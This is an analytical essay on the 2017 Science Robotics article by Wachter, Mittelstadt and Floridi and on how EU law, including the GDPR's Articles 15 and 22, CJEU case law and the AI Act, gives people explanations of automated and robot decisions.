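# "Transparent, explainable, and accountable AI for robotics" (2017): Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi on the law's gaps for robots

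## What the 2017 article argued and where it came from

*Transparent, explainable, and accountable AI for robotics* (2017) is a short policy article by the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, published in *Science Robotics* on 31 May 2017. It is about whether European law entitles people to learn how a robot reached a decision about them, and whether anyone has to answer for that decision. The most important law in question, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), had already been adopted but would not apply for another year. The one-sentence abstract concludes that "we need precise regulation and better methods to certify, explain, and audit inscrutable systems". An inscrutable system, also called opaque or a black box, is one whose route from input to output people cannot readily follow.

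### The argument

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) begin with three machines. A Tesla car classifies an object ahead as a pedestrian or another car. Knightscope's security robot, which patrols premises, classifies a person as a threat or not. Pepper, a companion robot, classifies its user's emotions. A mistake can lead to injury or unfair treatment, and the people affected may have no way to see how it happened. The authors use the machines only as illustrations and report no accident or false alarm involving any of them. For their general claim that automated systems can discriminate, copy biases and behave unexpectedly, they cite a survey they had co-written the year before.

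Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi worry about ordinary classification, which a robot does all the time and mostly without anyone noticing. Masterson's *Dangers of unregulated AI and robots loom* retold their car example for readers of *Cosmos* magazine as a choice between hitting a pedestrian and swerving and endangering the driver, a dilemma that does not appear in the original.

The GDPR governs the use of personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. That person is the data subject, and the company or authority that decides why and how to process the data is the controller. A patrol robot that films passers-by collects personal data, so whoever decides on that filming has a controller's duties. Under the right of access in Article 15, data subjects can obtain their data and, for certain automated decisions, "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22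 adds safeguards where a decision is "based solely on automated processing" and has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. The numbered recitals in the regulation's preamble guide the reading of the articles but are not binding by themselves.

Wachter and colleagues think these tools are too imprecise to hold robots to account. They write that the much-discussed "right to explanation" appears only in a recital, and that the right of access probably provides only a general overview of how a system works. The conditions of Article 22 may exclude many robots. They acknowledge that the variety of AI systems makes it hard to draft a right that is broad enough to protect more than a few people but not so broad that it could hamper innovation.

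Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi also object to writing separate rules for algorithms, AI and robots. Predictive policing software and a security robot both use automated processing to identify threats for the sake of public safety, so a person flagged by either has the same reason to want to know why. They accept that requirements should vary with a system's complexity and context, but they consider a robot's hardware a poor reason for different rules. This seems right for explanations, but less obviously so for physical injury, where hardware matters a great deal and where most of the European debate on robots was taking place.

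The article ends with three questions for research: how to build interpretable systems without losing performance, how to make systems accountable when they remain opaque, and how to recognise parallels between new systems so that regulators can set suitable requirements.

### Credit scoring, and a contrast between continents

Wachter and colleagues trace the legal concern with transparency in automated decision-making to two American laws of the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act. These laws were meant to make the credit industry more transparent and covered automated systems only indirectly. A consumer who suffers an adverse action, such as a refusal of credit, must receive notice of the reasons, even when an automated scoring system produced the result. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, which the GDPR replaced, addressed automation directly.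 Its right of access let individuals demand "knowledge of the logic involved" in automated decision-making, for example about their creditworthiness. The GDPR's phrase about "logic" therefore dates from about a generation before the robots the article discusses.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi saw the US and the EU diverging in their approaches to AI by 2017. Two 2016 reports from the US government's National Science and Technology Council put more weight on ethical design, education and self-regulation than on individual rights. The EU was still pursuing "hard" law, with rights that people can enforce. China was about to issue a national plan for AI, and the authors wondered which model it would follow. They noted that China's Cybersecurity Law already required certification of some software before deployment.

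The contrast is slightly overstated. As the authors acknowledge, the American credit laws remained in force. These laws entitle a refused applicant to the reasons for the refusal, which is closer to an explanation of one's own case than the general overview the authors expected from the GDPR. The American protection covers little besides credit, but there it looks stronger. One of the authors' two examples of Europe's "hard" approach was a non-binding parliamentary resolution.

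### The Parliament's resolution on robots

That resolution takes up a good part of the article. In the EU, the Commission, the Union's executive, proposes legislation, and the elected Parliament can formally ask it to do so. Mańko (2017), in *New laws needed for robots*, a note from the Parliament's research service, describes how the resolution was prepared. The Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group on robotics and AI in January 2015, which met ten times between May 2015 and September 2016 and heard stakeholders, scientists and lawyers. The committee's report followed in January 2017, under the Luxembourg member Mady Delvaux, and the full Parliament adopted the resolution on 16 February. Published counts of the vote differ, though both show a comfortable majority. The European Parliament's official summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 in favour, 138 against and 20 abstentions,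 whereas EU Reporter's *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence* (2017) gives 396, 123 and 85.

In *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose legislation on the legal questions it foresaw robotics and AI raising over the next 10 to 15 years. It thought it appropriate to start with civil liability, which determines who pays when a robot causes damage. The Commission was to weigh strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, against a "risk management" approach that places liability on whoever could have minimised the risk. It was also to study compulsory insurance, compensation funds and, in the long run, a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. Parliament also wanted a register of advanced robots and asked the Commission to consider a European agency for robotics and AI. An annexed charter offered codes of conduct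 for engineers and research ethics committees.

Transparency comes up in paragraph 12, under the heading of ethical principles. There members declared that "the rationale behind any decision" made with AI's help should always be available, if the decision can have "a substantive impact on one or more persons' lives". They added that people must always be able to reduce a system's computations to "a form comprehensible by humans". Advanced robots should carry a "black box" that records every transaction, including "the logic that contributed to its decisions". (The term here has nearly the opposite of its usual sense in this field: it means something like an aircraft's flight recorder.)

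Wachter and colleagues complain that the Parliament called for such tools without defining them, and the wording supports this. The paragraph doesn't specify who must supply the rationale, who may ask for it, or how detailed it must be. A recorder could satisfy an accident investigator without telling the person in front of the robot anything. But the paragraph covers more than their summary suggests in one respect, because a decision taken "with the aid of" AI can include one that a human signs off. Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover such decisions. If the Commission had turned that phrase into law, it would have closed one of the gaps that worried Wachter and colleagues.

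Parliament asked for a definition of a smart robot that includes "at least a minor physical support", so a security robot could fall under the proposed register while predictive policing software with the same task would not. This also supports Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi's argument that the split between hardware and software is dangerous.

They also noticed an omission. The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) contains the Legal Affairs Committee's draft and opinions from other committees. In its opinion of 23 November 2016, the Civil Liberties Committee wanted any EU legislation on robotics to comply with data protection rules. It listed "information obligations", "the right to obtain an explanation of a decision based on automated processing", privacy by design, data minimisation, purpose limitation, control mechanisms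 for data subjects and remedies.

The adopted resolution keeps most of this list but omits the first two items. The Legal Affairs Committee's draft, in the same document, already lacks them, so they were dropped before the plenary vote. Members later changed the relevant paragraph from a request for "a review" of the rules on cameras and sensors in robots to a request for clarification of those rules within the implementation of the GDPR.

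For Wachter and colleagues this was a second missed opportunity. The first came during the drafting of the GDPR, when the Parliament proposed a guaranteed right to explanation that ended up in a recital. How much was lost the second time is open to doubt. The resolution still demanded full compliance with data protection law, so whatever rights the GDPR contained applied to robots anyway, and a resolution could not have added to them. The Civil Liberties Committee had also listed the right to an explanation as though it already existed, which Wachter and colleagues denied, so repeating the phrase would have clarified little. The missed opportunity was political, since a clear request could have obliged the Commission to say what robot makers and operators must explain, and to whom.

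That found little support in the chamber. Kalogeraki (2017) summarised the debate of 15 February in *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, for *The Parliament Magazine*. Michał Boni, who had steered the Civil Liberties Committee's opinion, told members that this was not the time for strong regulation and that he preferred soft-law principles in a code of conduct. Carlos Moedas, the commissioner for research, answered that EU law already applied to robots. He named the rules on machinery and product safety, and the GDPR, which would cover any processing of personal data, including by robots. On liability, he promised consultation and a review of the existing directive on defective products.

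The Commission did not have to follow the resolution, but EU Reporter noted that it would have to give reasons for refusing. Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's files, records a formal response under the reference SP(2017)310. The next substantial document was the Commission's staff paper *Liability for emerging digital technologies* (April 2018). It cited the resolution as a call for updated liability rules, without mentioning rationale or logic. It offered a "first mapping" of the problems and passed them to an expert group. By mid-2019, according to *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019), the Commission had still not produced the proposal that Parliament had requested. It later drafted a directive on civil liability for AI, then withdrew it. On 3 December 2025 the Legal Affairs Committee, which had written the robotics report, voted down a proposal to challenge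 the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

### The authors and the Oxford programme

All three authors worked at the Oxford Internet Institute, a department of the University of Oxford, and at the Alan Turing Institute in London. Mittelstadt also had a post at University College London. The article largely condenses their earlier work. Two of its ten references are their own, and much of the argument relies on them. "The ethics of algorithms: Mapping the debate", which the three published in 2016 with Patrick Allo and Mariarosaria Taddeo, supports the opening claims about bias and inscrutability and is cited again at the end on auditing. A longer legal paper from 2017, which argues that the GDPR contains no right to explanation, supports the article's reading of the regulation. The *Science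 Robotics* article adds the application to robots and the criticism of the Parliament's resolution.

The article predates Oxford's research programme on the Governance of Emerging Technologies, with which readers may associate it. The programme ran from January 2019 to December 2024, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Programme on the Governance of Emerging Technologies*. The institute announced it in a press release of 16 December 2019, *New research to explore governance of emerging technologies*, when it still expected the programme to run until 2022. Wachter and Mittelstadt coordinated the programme with Chris Russell, a specialist in machine learning. Floridi was not a coordinator. The first funders included the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy and the philanthropic organisation Luminate.

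Even so, the programme clearly continued the article's subject. Its first theme was accountability and explainability, alongside data and inferences, and bias and fairness. Two of its four opening projects, "Explaining Black-Box Decisions" and "Ethical Auditing for Automated Decision-Making", took up questions that the article had left for research. Mittelstadt said at the launch that the programme brought together work already under way at the institute. *Towards better governance of emerging technologies*, the University of Oxford's account of the programme's results, has as its main example a method for explaining the decisions of opaque systems, while the other results it describes concern inferred data and discrimination, and none concern robots.

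The article can fairly be called a forerunner of the programme, since its theme and two of its authors link it to that work. The Oxford Internet Institute's overview of the programme describes lines of research without naming any papers, so it does not mention the article. According to the overview's dates, the programme ended almost two years ago, though the overview still invites new collaborators.

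## Whether European law gives people a right to an explanation

Wachter and colleagues found the "right to explanation" only in a recital, and expected the right of access to provide little more than a general overview. Both conclusions relied on their own legal paper, *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They had posted it online in January 2017, and the journal *International Data Privacy Law* published it on 3 June, three days after the robotics article came out. In February 2025 the EU's highest court disagreed with the paper on the main point, but the ruling contradicted less of the paper than its title might suggest.

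### What would count as an explanation

Wachter and colleagues first distinguish explanations by subject and timing. An explanation may describe the system's general logic, purpose and expected consequences, or the reasons and circumstances that produced a particular decision about a person. The person may receive it before or after the decision.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi use credit scoring as an example. Before a program scores an applicant, its provider can tell her how the system works in general, including what types of data it considers, what categories its decision tree contains, and that lenders use the score to set terms such as the interest rate. Afterwards, the provider can also tell her the score, which data counted in her case, and how much weight each item had. Only this additional information explains her own result, and normally nobody can supply it before the result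 exists. Simple or linear models are an exception, they say, because an applicant can predict her result in advance if the provider discloses the model in full.

In the public debate of 2016, a "right to explanation" meant a right to have a decision about oneself explained after it was made. The best-known source was Goodman and Flaxman (2016), *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*. They wrote for machine-learning researchers and discussed the law only briefly. They point to the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" and suggest that any adequate explanation would at least show how input features relate to predictions. One could then ask whether a model is less likely to recommend a loan to a minority applicant, or which features matter most. These questions are about a model rather than one applicant, so the body of the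 paper sets a lower standard than the abstract, which refers to explaining a decision made about a particular user.

Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR grants only a right to an account of the system, which they called a "right to be informed". Later that year Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, objected to both the label and this reading of the law. The title of Wachter and colleagues' paper denies that a right to explanation exists, but its text concedes a limited right to an explanation of how systems function. Selbst and Powles feared that the first defendant in a case on the provision would cite that title to escape its duties. Their complaint about the title is fair. Both sides agreed that the GDPR requires some explanation, but they disagreed about how much it must tell a person about her own case.

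### Article 22(3) and Recital 71

Article 22(3) is the most natural place to look for a right to an explanation, because it lists what a controller must offer when it makes an automated decision under a contract or with explicit consent. It gives the person "at least" the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Recital 71 has nearly the same list, but adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Wachter and colleagues accept that if the recital were binding, people would have the right to an explanation described in public debate.

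Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argue that a recital to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) cannot create a right to an explanation. They cite a 1989 judgment in which the Court of Justice said that a recital may help interpret a legal rule but cannot itself be one. They find the minimum list of safeguards in Article 22(3) clear without help from a recital. They also argue that, in fairness, controllers who face fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide turnover should be able to read their duties in the binding text.

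The strongest evidence Wachter and colleagues offer is the drafting history. The Commission's 2012 proposal contained no right to an explanation. In November 2013 the Parliament's Civil Liberties Committee proposed one in what is now Article 22, where it would have bound controllers. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, suggested in its December 2014 draft putting the explanation in a recital instead. The three institutions then negotiated a final text that adopted the Council's solution. Wachter and colleagues conclude that legislators deliberately left the right out of Article 22.

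Selbst and Powles call this history inconclusive. Negotiators made and rejected many proposals, and their failure to agree on an addition to the old Directive does not show that they opposed it. They may also have thought that the information duties in Articles 12 to 15 covered the matter. These points weaken the inference, but it still has some force because the Council's draft shows that someone chose to put these words in the recital.

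The recital is less clear than either side made it sound, because it doesn't specify which "assessment" it means. In an early version of their paper, Goodman and Flaxman inserted "algorithmic" before the word. Selbst and Powles, quoting the Parliament's draft, inserted "human". The draft supports Selbst and Powles, because it demanded "human assessment, including an explanation of the decision reached after such an assessment". Under that wording, the explanation might have been the reviewing employee's account of the decision rather than an account of the machine. The recital kept the phrase about an explanation but dropped the sentence that showed which assessment it meant.

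Edwards and Veale's *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) was also sceptical. They read Article 22 mainly as a right to stop the processing unless a human reviews the decision, and thought the article and recital together "cannot firmly be said to mandate a right to explanation".

Wachter and colleagues wrote that courts might one day read a right to explanation into Article 22(3), because a person can hardly contest a decision she does not understand. The rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy would support this interpretation. They considered this interpretation one of the two most plausible ways for the right to emerge, and their first recommendation was that legislators add the right to Article 22(3).

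### Articles 13 and 14

Articles 13 and 14 require controllers to inform people without waiting for a request. For automated decisions within Article 22, the notice must include "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and "envisaged consequences" of the processing. The published version of Goodman and Flaxman's argument relies on the phrase about logic and on the safeguards in Article 22.

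Wachter and colleagues object that the notice comes too early. A controller that collects data from the person must inform her at that point, and one that obtains the data elsewhere has about a month to do so. The decision usually hasn't been made by then, so the notice can only describe the system. They also make the smaller point that the notice provisions refer to paragraphs 1 and 4 of Article 22, while the safeguards are in paragraph 3.

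Selbst and Powles dispute the timing argument on technical grounds. A trained model generally returns the same output for the same inputs, so someone with a full account of the model and the applicant's data could work out her result before the lender announces it. Wachter and colleagues had classed "case-specific decision rules" and the weighting of features as information about individual decisions, but the model applies the same rules and weights to every application.

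This is right about such models, but it proves less than Selbst and Powles want. Neither side thinks that the GDPR requires a complete account of the model, and a partial one can easily fail to explain a decision. From a list of features, a loan applicant could learn what the lender considered but not why it refused her. Selbst and Powles would reply that such a list is not "meaningful", but the dispute would then be about the meaning of that word rather than about timing. Their argument also applies better to loans than to robots, because a loan applicant knows her own income and address. A passer-by whom a security robot classifies as a threat would first have to request the camera images, and could do little with them even if she also had the model.

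### Article 15

The right of access in Article 15 uses the same words but has no timing problem, because a data subject can make the request after a refusal. Wachter and colleagues admit that the wording alone cannot rule out an explanation of a past decision, but they doubt that Article 15 requires one. "Envisaged consequences" refers to future effects, and the German version refers to the effects that the controller intends. If the legislators had wanted Article 15 to cover individual decisions, they could have repeated the recital's phrase about "the decision reached".

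Their other evidence comes from two decades of practice under the 1995 Directive, which already gave people access to the "logic involved". French and British law let people learn which factors a controller took into account, but not the exact weight of each. Germany had enacted a separate right to have an unfavourable automated decision explained, which would have been unnecessary if the right of access already provided it. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice protected a credit agency's scoring formula as a trade secret. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi acknowledge that this judgment is limited support, because the court found that a human had taken the decision and so did not rule on how much of an automated decision's logic a controller must reveal. Austrian practice was less consistent. In 2007 its data protection commission suggested that access could extend to the criteria and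 their weights, subject to trade secrets.

Selbst and Powles find the argument circular. They say Wachter and colleagues read the phrase narrowly in Articles 13 and 14 because of the timing, then applied that reading to an article where the timing is different. They add that the national precedents came from a few countries and concerned a law that the GDPR repealed, and that the GDPR added the word "meaningful" and the right to contest a decision. Selbst and Powles instead propose a functional test, under which information is meaningful if it enables the person to do something, at a minimum to exercise her rights. For example, she should understand a decision well enough to judge whether she has a discrimination claim.

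This seems the better reading of a law that gives people both information and a right to contest decisions, but it was not obvious in 2017. That October, Europe's data protection authorities issued draft guidelines, which Selbst and Powles quote in their footnotes. In one passage, the authorities wrote that Article 15 implies a general form of oversight, not a right to have a particular decision explained. In another, they wrote that people can challenge a decision only if they fully understand how it was made. Wachter and colleagues themselves called it "plausible (but unlikely)" that courts would find the stronger right in Article 15.

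### The refused phone contract

The case that led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract that would have cost 10 euros a month. The credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet had used an automated assessment and found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, claiming that trade secrecy excused it from telling her any more, and lost in October 2019. It had given CK a score and said that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. The Austrian court considered this too little for her to understand how the company had arrived at the score.

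CK won, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that the company had done enough, although it had disclosed nothing further. CK sued again, and the Administrative Court in Vienna asked an expert what the company owed her. The expert listed her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert said the company should also provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The court had reason to be suspicious, because the score the company gave CK showed very good credit standing.

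It referred the case to the Court of Justice in 2022. The Court began with the wording and, much as Selbst and Powles had done, compared the language versions of "meaningful", which variously suggest that the information must be useful, important or intelligible. It treated these senses as complementary. It then reasoned that, when a decision is solely automated, the provision's main purpose is to let people express their view and contest the decision under Article 22(3), which they cannot fully do without understanding the reasons for it. Citing Recital 71 in support, the Court concluded in paragraph 57 that Article 15 gives the data subject "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism worked and the result it produced.

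The explanation must set out "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. Under paragraph 59, a controller cannot meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The formula on the expert's list would therefore not have been enough by itself. The controller also cannot use the system's complexity as an excuse. For profiling like CK's, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is close to what researchers call a counterfactual explanation. If the company's actual assessment differed from the score it had disclosed, it had to explain the difference.

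The Court held that a controller that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies where an explanation would reveal other people's data. The Court also held that the GDPR does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally excluded access where it would compromise a business secret.

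### What is left of the 2017 view

Wachter and colleagues were wrong to think Article 15 unlikely to support a right to an explanation, at least as the law now stands. The Court held that a general overview is not enough if it leaves a person unable to understand her own result. It applied to Article 15 an argument they had foreseen for Article 22(3), that nobody can contest what she does not understand. The resulting right is wider than the one they had imagined. As they pointed out, the safeguards in Article 22(3) do not apply to automated decisions that national or EU law authorises, but Article 15 has no such exception.

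Other parts of the paper's argument still hold. The Court used Recital 71 to interpret a binding article, a role the paper had accepted for recitals, and did not treat the recital as a source of rights by itself. It did not require controllers to publish their algorithms. Trade secrets can still limit an explanation, although a controller can no longer settle the matter by invoking them. The timing argument also holds for a notice given before any decision, since a controller cannot explain a result that does not yet exist. The paper's complaint about imprecise drafting looks justified, because the GDPR had applied for almost seven years before the Court said what "meaningful information" required.

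Some of that imprecision remains. "Procedure and principles" sounds like a description of a system, while an explanation "of the result" has to deal with the individual. The Court said that the Vienna court could accept the comparison with changed data, but did not make it a rule for every controller. National authorities and courts will have to decide how much detail is enough, and the answer may differ between a patrol robot's classification of a camera image and a credit score. Selbst and Powles concluded in 2017 that a controller cannot lawfully use a technology if no adequate explanation is possible.

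The ruling also binds other national courts that face a similar issue, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Twelve days after the ruling, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial services about it. In September 2025 the privacy organisation noyb (2025) published a redacted decision, apparently by the same authority, against a company that calculated and passed on an automated "RiskIndicator". The company had breached Article 22(1). It had also breached Articles 14 and 15, in part by failing to tell the person about the automated decision-making and its logic.

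On 11 June 2026 Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), confirmed that people can demand an explanation under Article 15(1)(h) only where there has been an actual automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect. It had already ruled in December 2025 that a mere possibility of harm is not enough. In the June case the lower court had made no findings about any specific automated decision or its effects, so it remained unclear whether the person had a right to an explanation.

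## Which robot decisions the GDPR's safeguards cover

The Austrian court's demand for an actual automated decision bears directly on the paper's most robot-specific argument, that the word "solely" in Article 22 might exclude many robots. In high-risk areas such as transport, people are reluctant to remove humans entirely from the loop. A robot with a human supervisor may therefore not decide "solely" by automated means, and then the person affected cannot rely on the safeguards. Wachter and colleagues found it ironic that keeping a human involved out of caution could make the system less accountable.

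The argument depends on an unstated premise, that even slight human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22. It also makes accountability depend heavily on that article. The irony is real for explanations but weaker for responsibility. If a guard or a surgeon really makes the decision, the person affected already has the human judgment that Article 22(3) would let her demand, and there is someone to hold responsible. She does lose information about the machine's logic, because Article 15 guarantees it only for decisions that meet Article 22's conditions.

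### The three conditions

The leading ruling on Article 22 is the Court of Justice's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. The Court counted three conditions in the article: there must be a "decision", it must be solely automated, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect.

Article 22 is worded as a "right" not to be subject to such decisions, but the Court read it as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. A controller may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Without one of these exceptions, an operator must not let its robot make such decisions, even if it can explain them.

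The GDPR does not define "decision". The Court gave the word a broad meaning, partly because Recital 71 says that a decision "may include a measure". A robot's refusal to open a gate could probably count as a decision.

The most detailed guidance on "solely" comes from Europe's data protection authorities, who finalised their guidelines on automated decisions in February 2018. They wrote that a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies the system's output and has no actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. Human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. The authorities also expected controllers to record how far, and at what stage, a human takes part. These guidelines do not bind courts, but they contradict the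 premise that any human involvement is enough to avoid Article 22.

Wachter and colleagues complained that the GDPR does not define "legal" or "significant" effects and gives only two examples, automatic refusals of online credit and automated recruiting. The guidelines clarified some of this. A legal effect changes someone's rights or status, as when an authority denies a benefit or a company cancels a contract. A similarly significant effect might considerably change a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, last a long time, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. The authorities' main examples are access to credit, jobs, health care and education, none of which resembles an encounter with a robot.

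### When a score is already the decision

OQ, the woman in the SCHUFA case, was refused a loan after the agency gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data. It told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. A company that supplies a security robot could likewise say that the guard who receives the robot's alerts makes the decisions.

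The Court of Justice rejected this defence. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a consumer's loan application in almost all cases where the score was insufficient. The Court held that when a lender draws "strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score is itself an automated decision that significantly affects the applicant. Otherwise companies could easily get around Article 22 by splitting the work between them. The agency would not have to disclose the logic behind its score because it had made no decision, and the bank could not disclose it because it generally does not have that information.

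How far the ruling reaches depends on the facts. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that the score counted as a decision because of the finding about how banks used it. A score that lenders merely weighed alongside other evidence might not count. But the ruling weakens the 2017 argument, since Article 22 may now cover a machine's output even when a human takes the last step.

### A patrol robot, a companion robot and a car

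SCHUFA was about credit, so applying it to the article's three robots requires inference. Wachter and colleagues wrote in the caption to their only figure that a robot that detects threat or mood could have "significant" effects, but that it was unclear whether the safeguards covered such decisions.

A patrol robot that flags someone as a threat films her and evaluates her behaviour or movements, which the GDPR includes in its definition of profiling. If the operator could identify her from the footage, it is processing personal data. Guards then decide what to do. If they check each alert and dismiss many of them, the decision is theirs and Article 22 does not apply. If they remove nearly everyone the robot flags, the alert starts to resemble SCHUFA's score. The best evidence of which case applies would be a record of how often guards overrule the robot.

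This is less certain when one company both runs the robot and employs the guards. In SCHUFA, the Court stressed that the case involved three parties, and worried that neither company could or would inform the applicant. That reasoning fits a security firm whose robot sends alerts to a shopping centre's own guards. A company that does both jobs has the information and makes the decision, so this gap in information does not arise. The guidelines' test of real involvement then matters more. A guard who has seconds to act and cannot see what triggered the alert can hardly consider all the relevant data.

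The effect on the person also varies, from a second look by a guard, which is trivial, to exclusion from a railway station, which could well be significant. If all three conditions hold, only a law that authorises the decision could make it lawful, because a passer-by has no contract with the operator and has not consented. The safeguards in Article 22(3) would not apply then, although the authorising law would need suitable safeguards of its own.

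If the police run the robot to prevent or investigate crime, Directive 2016/680 governs the data instead of the GDPR. The directive has its own restriction on solely automated decisions, but its right of access does not mention the logic involved. So EU data protection law can treat a shopping centre's security robot, which falls under the GDPR, differently from predictive policing software, which generally falls under the directive. Wachter and colleagues warned against treating such systems differently, although here the difference depends on who operates them rather than whether they have a body.

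A companion robot at home normally responds to its user's mood without human involvement, so whether its decisions are solely automated is rarely in doubt. The user's face and voice are personal data, and inferring her mood from them evaluates her. It is harder to show that the effect on her is significant enough for Article 22, because talking more softly to someone classified as sad is not comparable to refusing her a loan. The guidelines recognise that processing with little effect on most people can significantly affect vulnerable adults, which could matter for an isolated elderly user. Recital 71 also says that solely automated decisions with significant effects should not concern a child. The case for applying Article 22 is much stronger if the readings leave the home. If a care provider relied heavily on them to change someone's treatment, SCHUFA suggests that the mood reading could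 itself be the decision.

The GDPR does not apply to what private individuals do purely for personal or household purposes. An owner who lets the robot read a guest's face at dinner therefore does not have to tell the guest how it works. A manufacturer that collects the readings on its own servers and decides how to use them is not exempt. But if the robot keeps everything on the device and the manufacturer receives nothing, there may be no controller the guest can ask for this information.

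The car is the hardest case to fit into Article 22. It may film a recognisable pedestrian, but it only has to classify her as a pedestrian, which does not involve assessing her as an individual. If it discards the image at once and nobody could identify her from it, it may not be processing personal data at all. Article 22 does not strictly require profiling, so braking, or failing to brake, could still count as a "measure" with a very serious effect. But the article would then prohibit automatic braking for pedestrians unless a law authorised it, since pedestrians have no contract with the carmaker and cannot consent in time. Legislators are very unlikely to have intended this.

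The driver's supervision matters less here than the 2017 argument suggests. A driver who must watch the road but cannot react before the car does has no real influence on the decision to brake, so that decision could well be solely automated under the guidelines. The pedestrian probably remains unprotected anyway, because of what the car does with her data. Transport is therefore a poor example of the irony that Wachter and colleagues described, and the patrol robot is a much better one. Drivers are closer to the SCHUFA case, because Article 22 could apply if a carmaker scored someone's driving and an insurer drew strongly on the score when deciding whether to cover her.

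### Decisions that a human makes with an AI system's help

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, covers some decisions that the GDPR's safeguards miss because a human is involved. It applies when a deployer (an organisation using an AI system) takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems. The person affected can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision (European Commission AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*, text as consolidated at 27 July 2026). This right applies even if a human reviews the output and makes the final choice. Article 86 thus makes a narrower version of the Parliament's 2017 request binding law.

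The decision must still have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. EU or national law can provide exceptions, and Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides the right. Because the Court found a right to an explanation in Article 15 of the GDPR, Article 86 should matter mainly for decisions in which a human really takes part.

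For robots, the narrowest limit is the list of systems. Article 86 covers only those in Annex III of the Act, and not those in its point 2, which concerns critical infrastructure such as the management of road traffic. The annex lists uses, so a robot qualifies only if its software performs one of them:

- A patrol robot that identifies people remotely by their faces could qualify. One that flags loitering from movement alone probably would not, at least in private hands.
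- A companion robot that recognises emotions performs a listed use. But someone who uses it privately at home is not a deployer under the Act, whereas a care home would be.
- A car's braking system is not on the list, as the EU regulates vehicle safety mainly through type-approval law.

The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most of its provisions. On 16 June 2026 the Parliament approved amendments postponing the obligations for high-risk systems, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The draft report from the Parliament's committees had proposed 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, according to the European Outdoor Group's *Publication of the IMCO-LIBE draft report and amendments on the AI Omnibus*.

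Article 86, which gives the right to an explanation, is in the Act's chapter on enforcement. The classification of high-risk systems and the duties of providers and deployers are in another chapter, so postponing those duties does not by itself delay the right, which may formally have applied since August. But someone who invokes it must show that the system is high-risk, and a deployer may struggle to explain a system before its provider has to document it. The right will therefore probably have little practical effect until the postponed rules apply, which would be in December 2027 on the committees' timetable.

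### The proposal to reword Article 22

The Commission proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025, in the Digital Omnibus package (file 2025/0360). Under the proposal, a decision with legal or similarly significant effects "may be based solely on automated processing", but only in the three situations the GDPR already allows. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that Article 22 would no longer be structured as a prohibition with limited exceptions.

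The objection is partly about emphasis, since a permission limited to three cases allows the same decisions as a prohibition with three exceptions. A more practical change was the Commission's proposal to count an automated decision as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". A lender could then automate its refusals even if its staff could easily have made them.

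The Council has moved back towards the existing text. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed the apparent removal of the new structure from the first compromise. In an explanatory note of 17 April, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the Presidency wrote that its second compromise preserved the prohibition and the "rights-based nature" of Article 22. The third compromise, the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) of 21 May, again begins with the data subject's right not to be subject to such a decision. But its recital 38 keeps the point about contracts, that a controller may automate a decision even if a human could also have taken it. If that point remains only in the recital, its status will be as weak as that of the words about an explanation in Recital 71.

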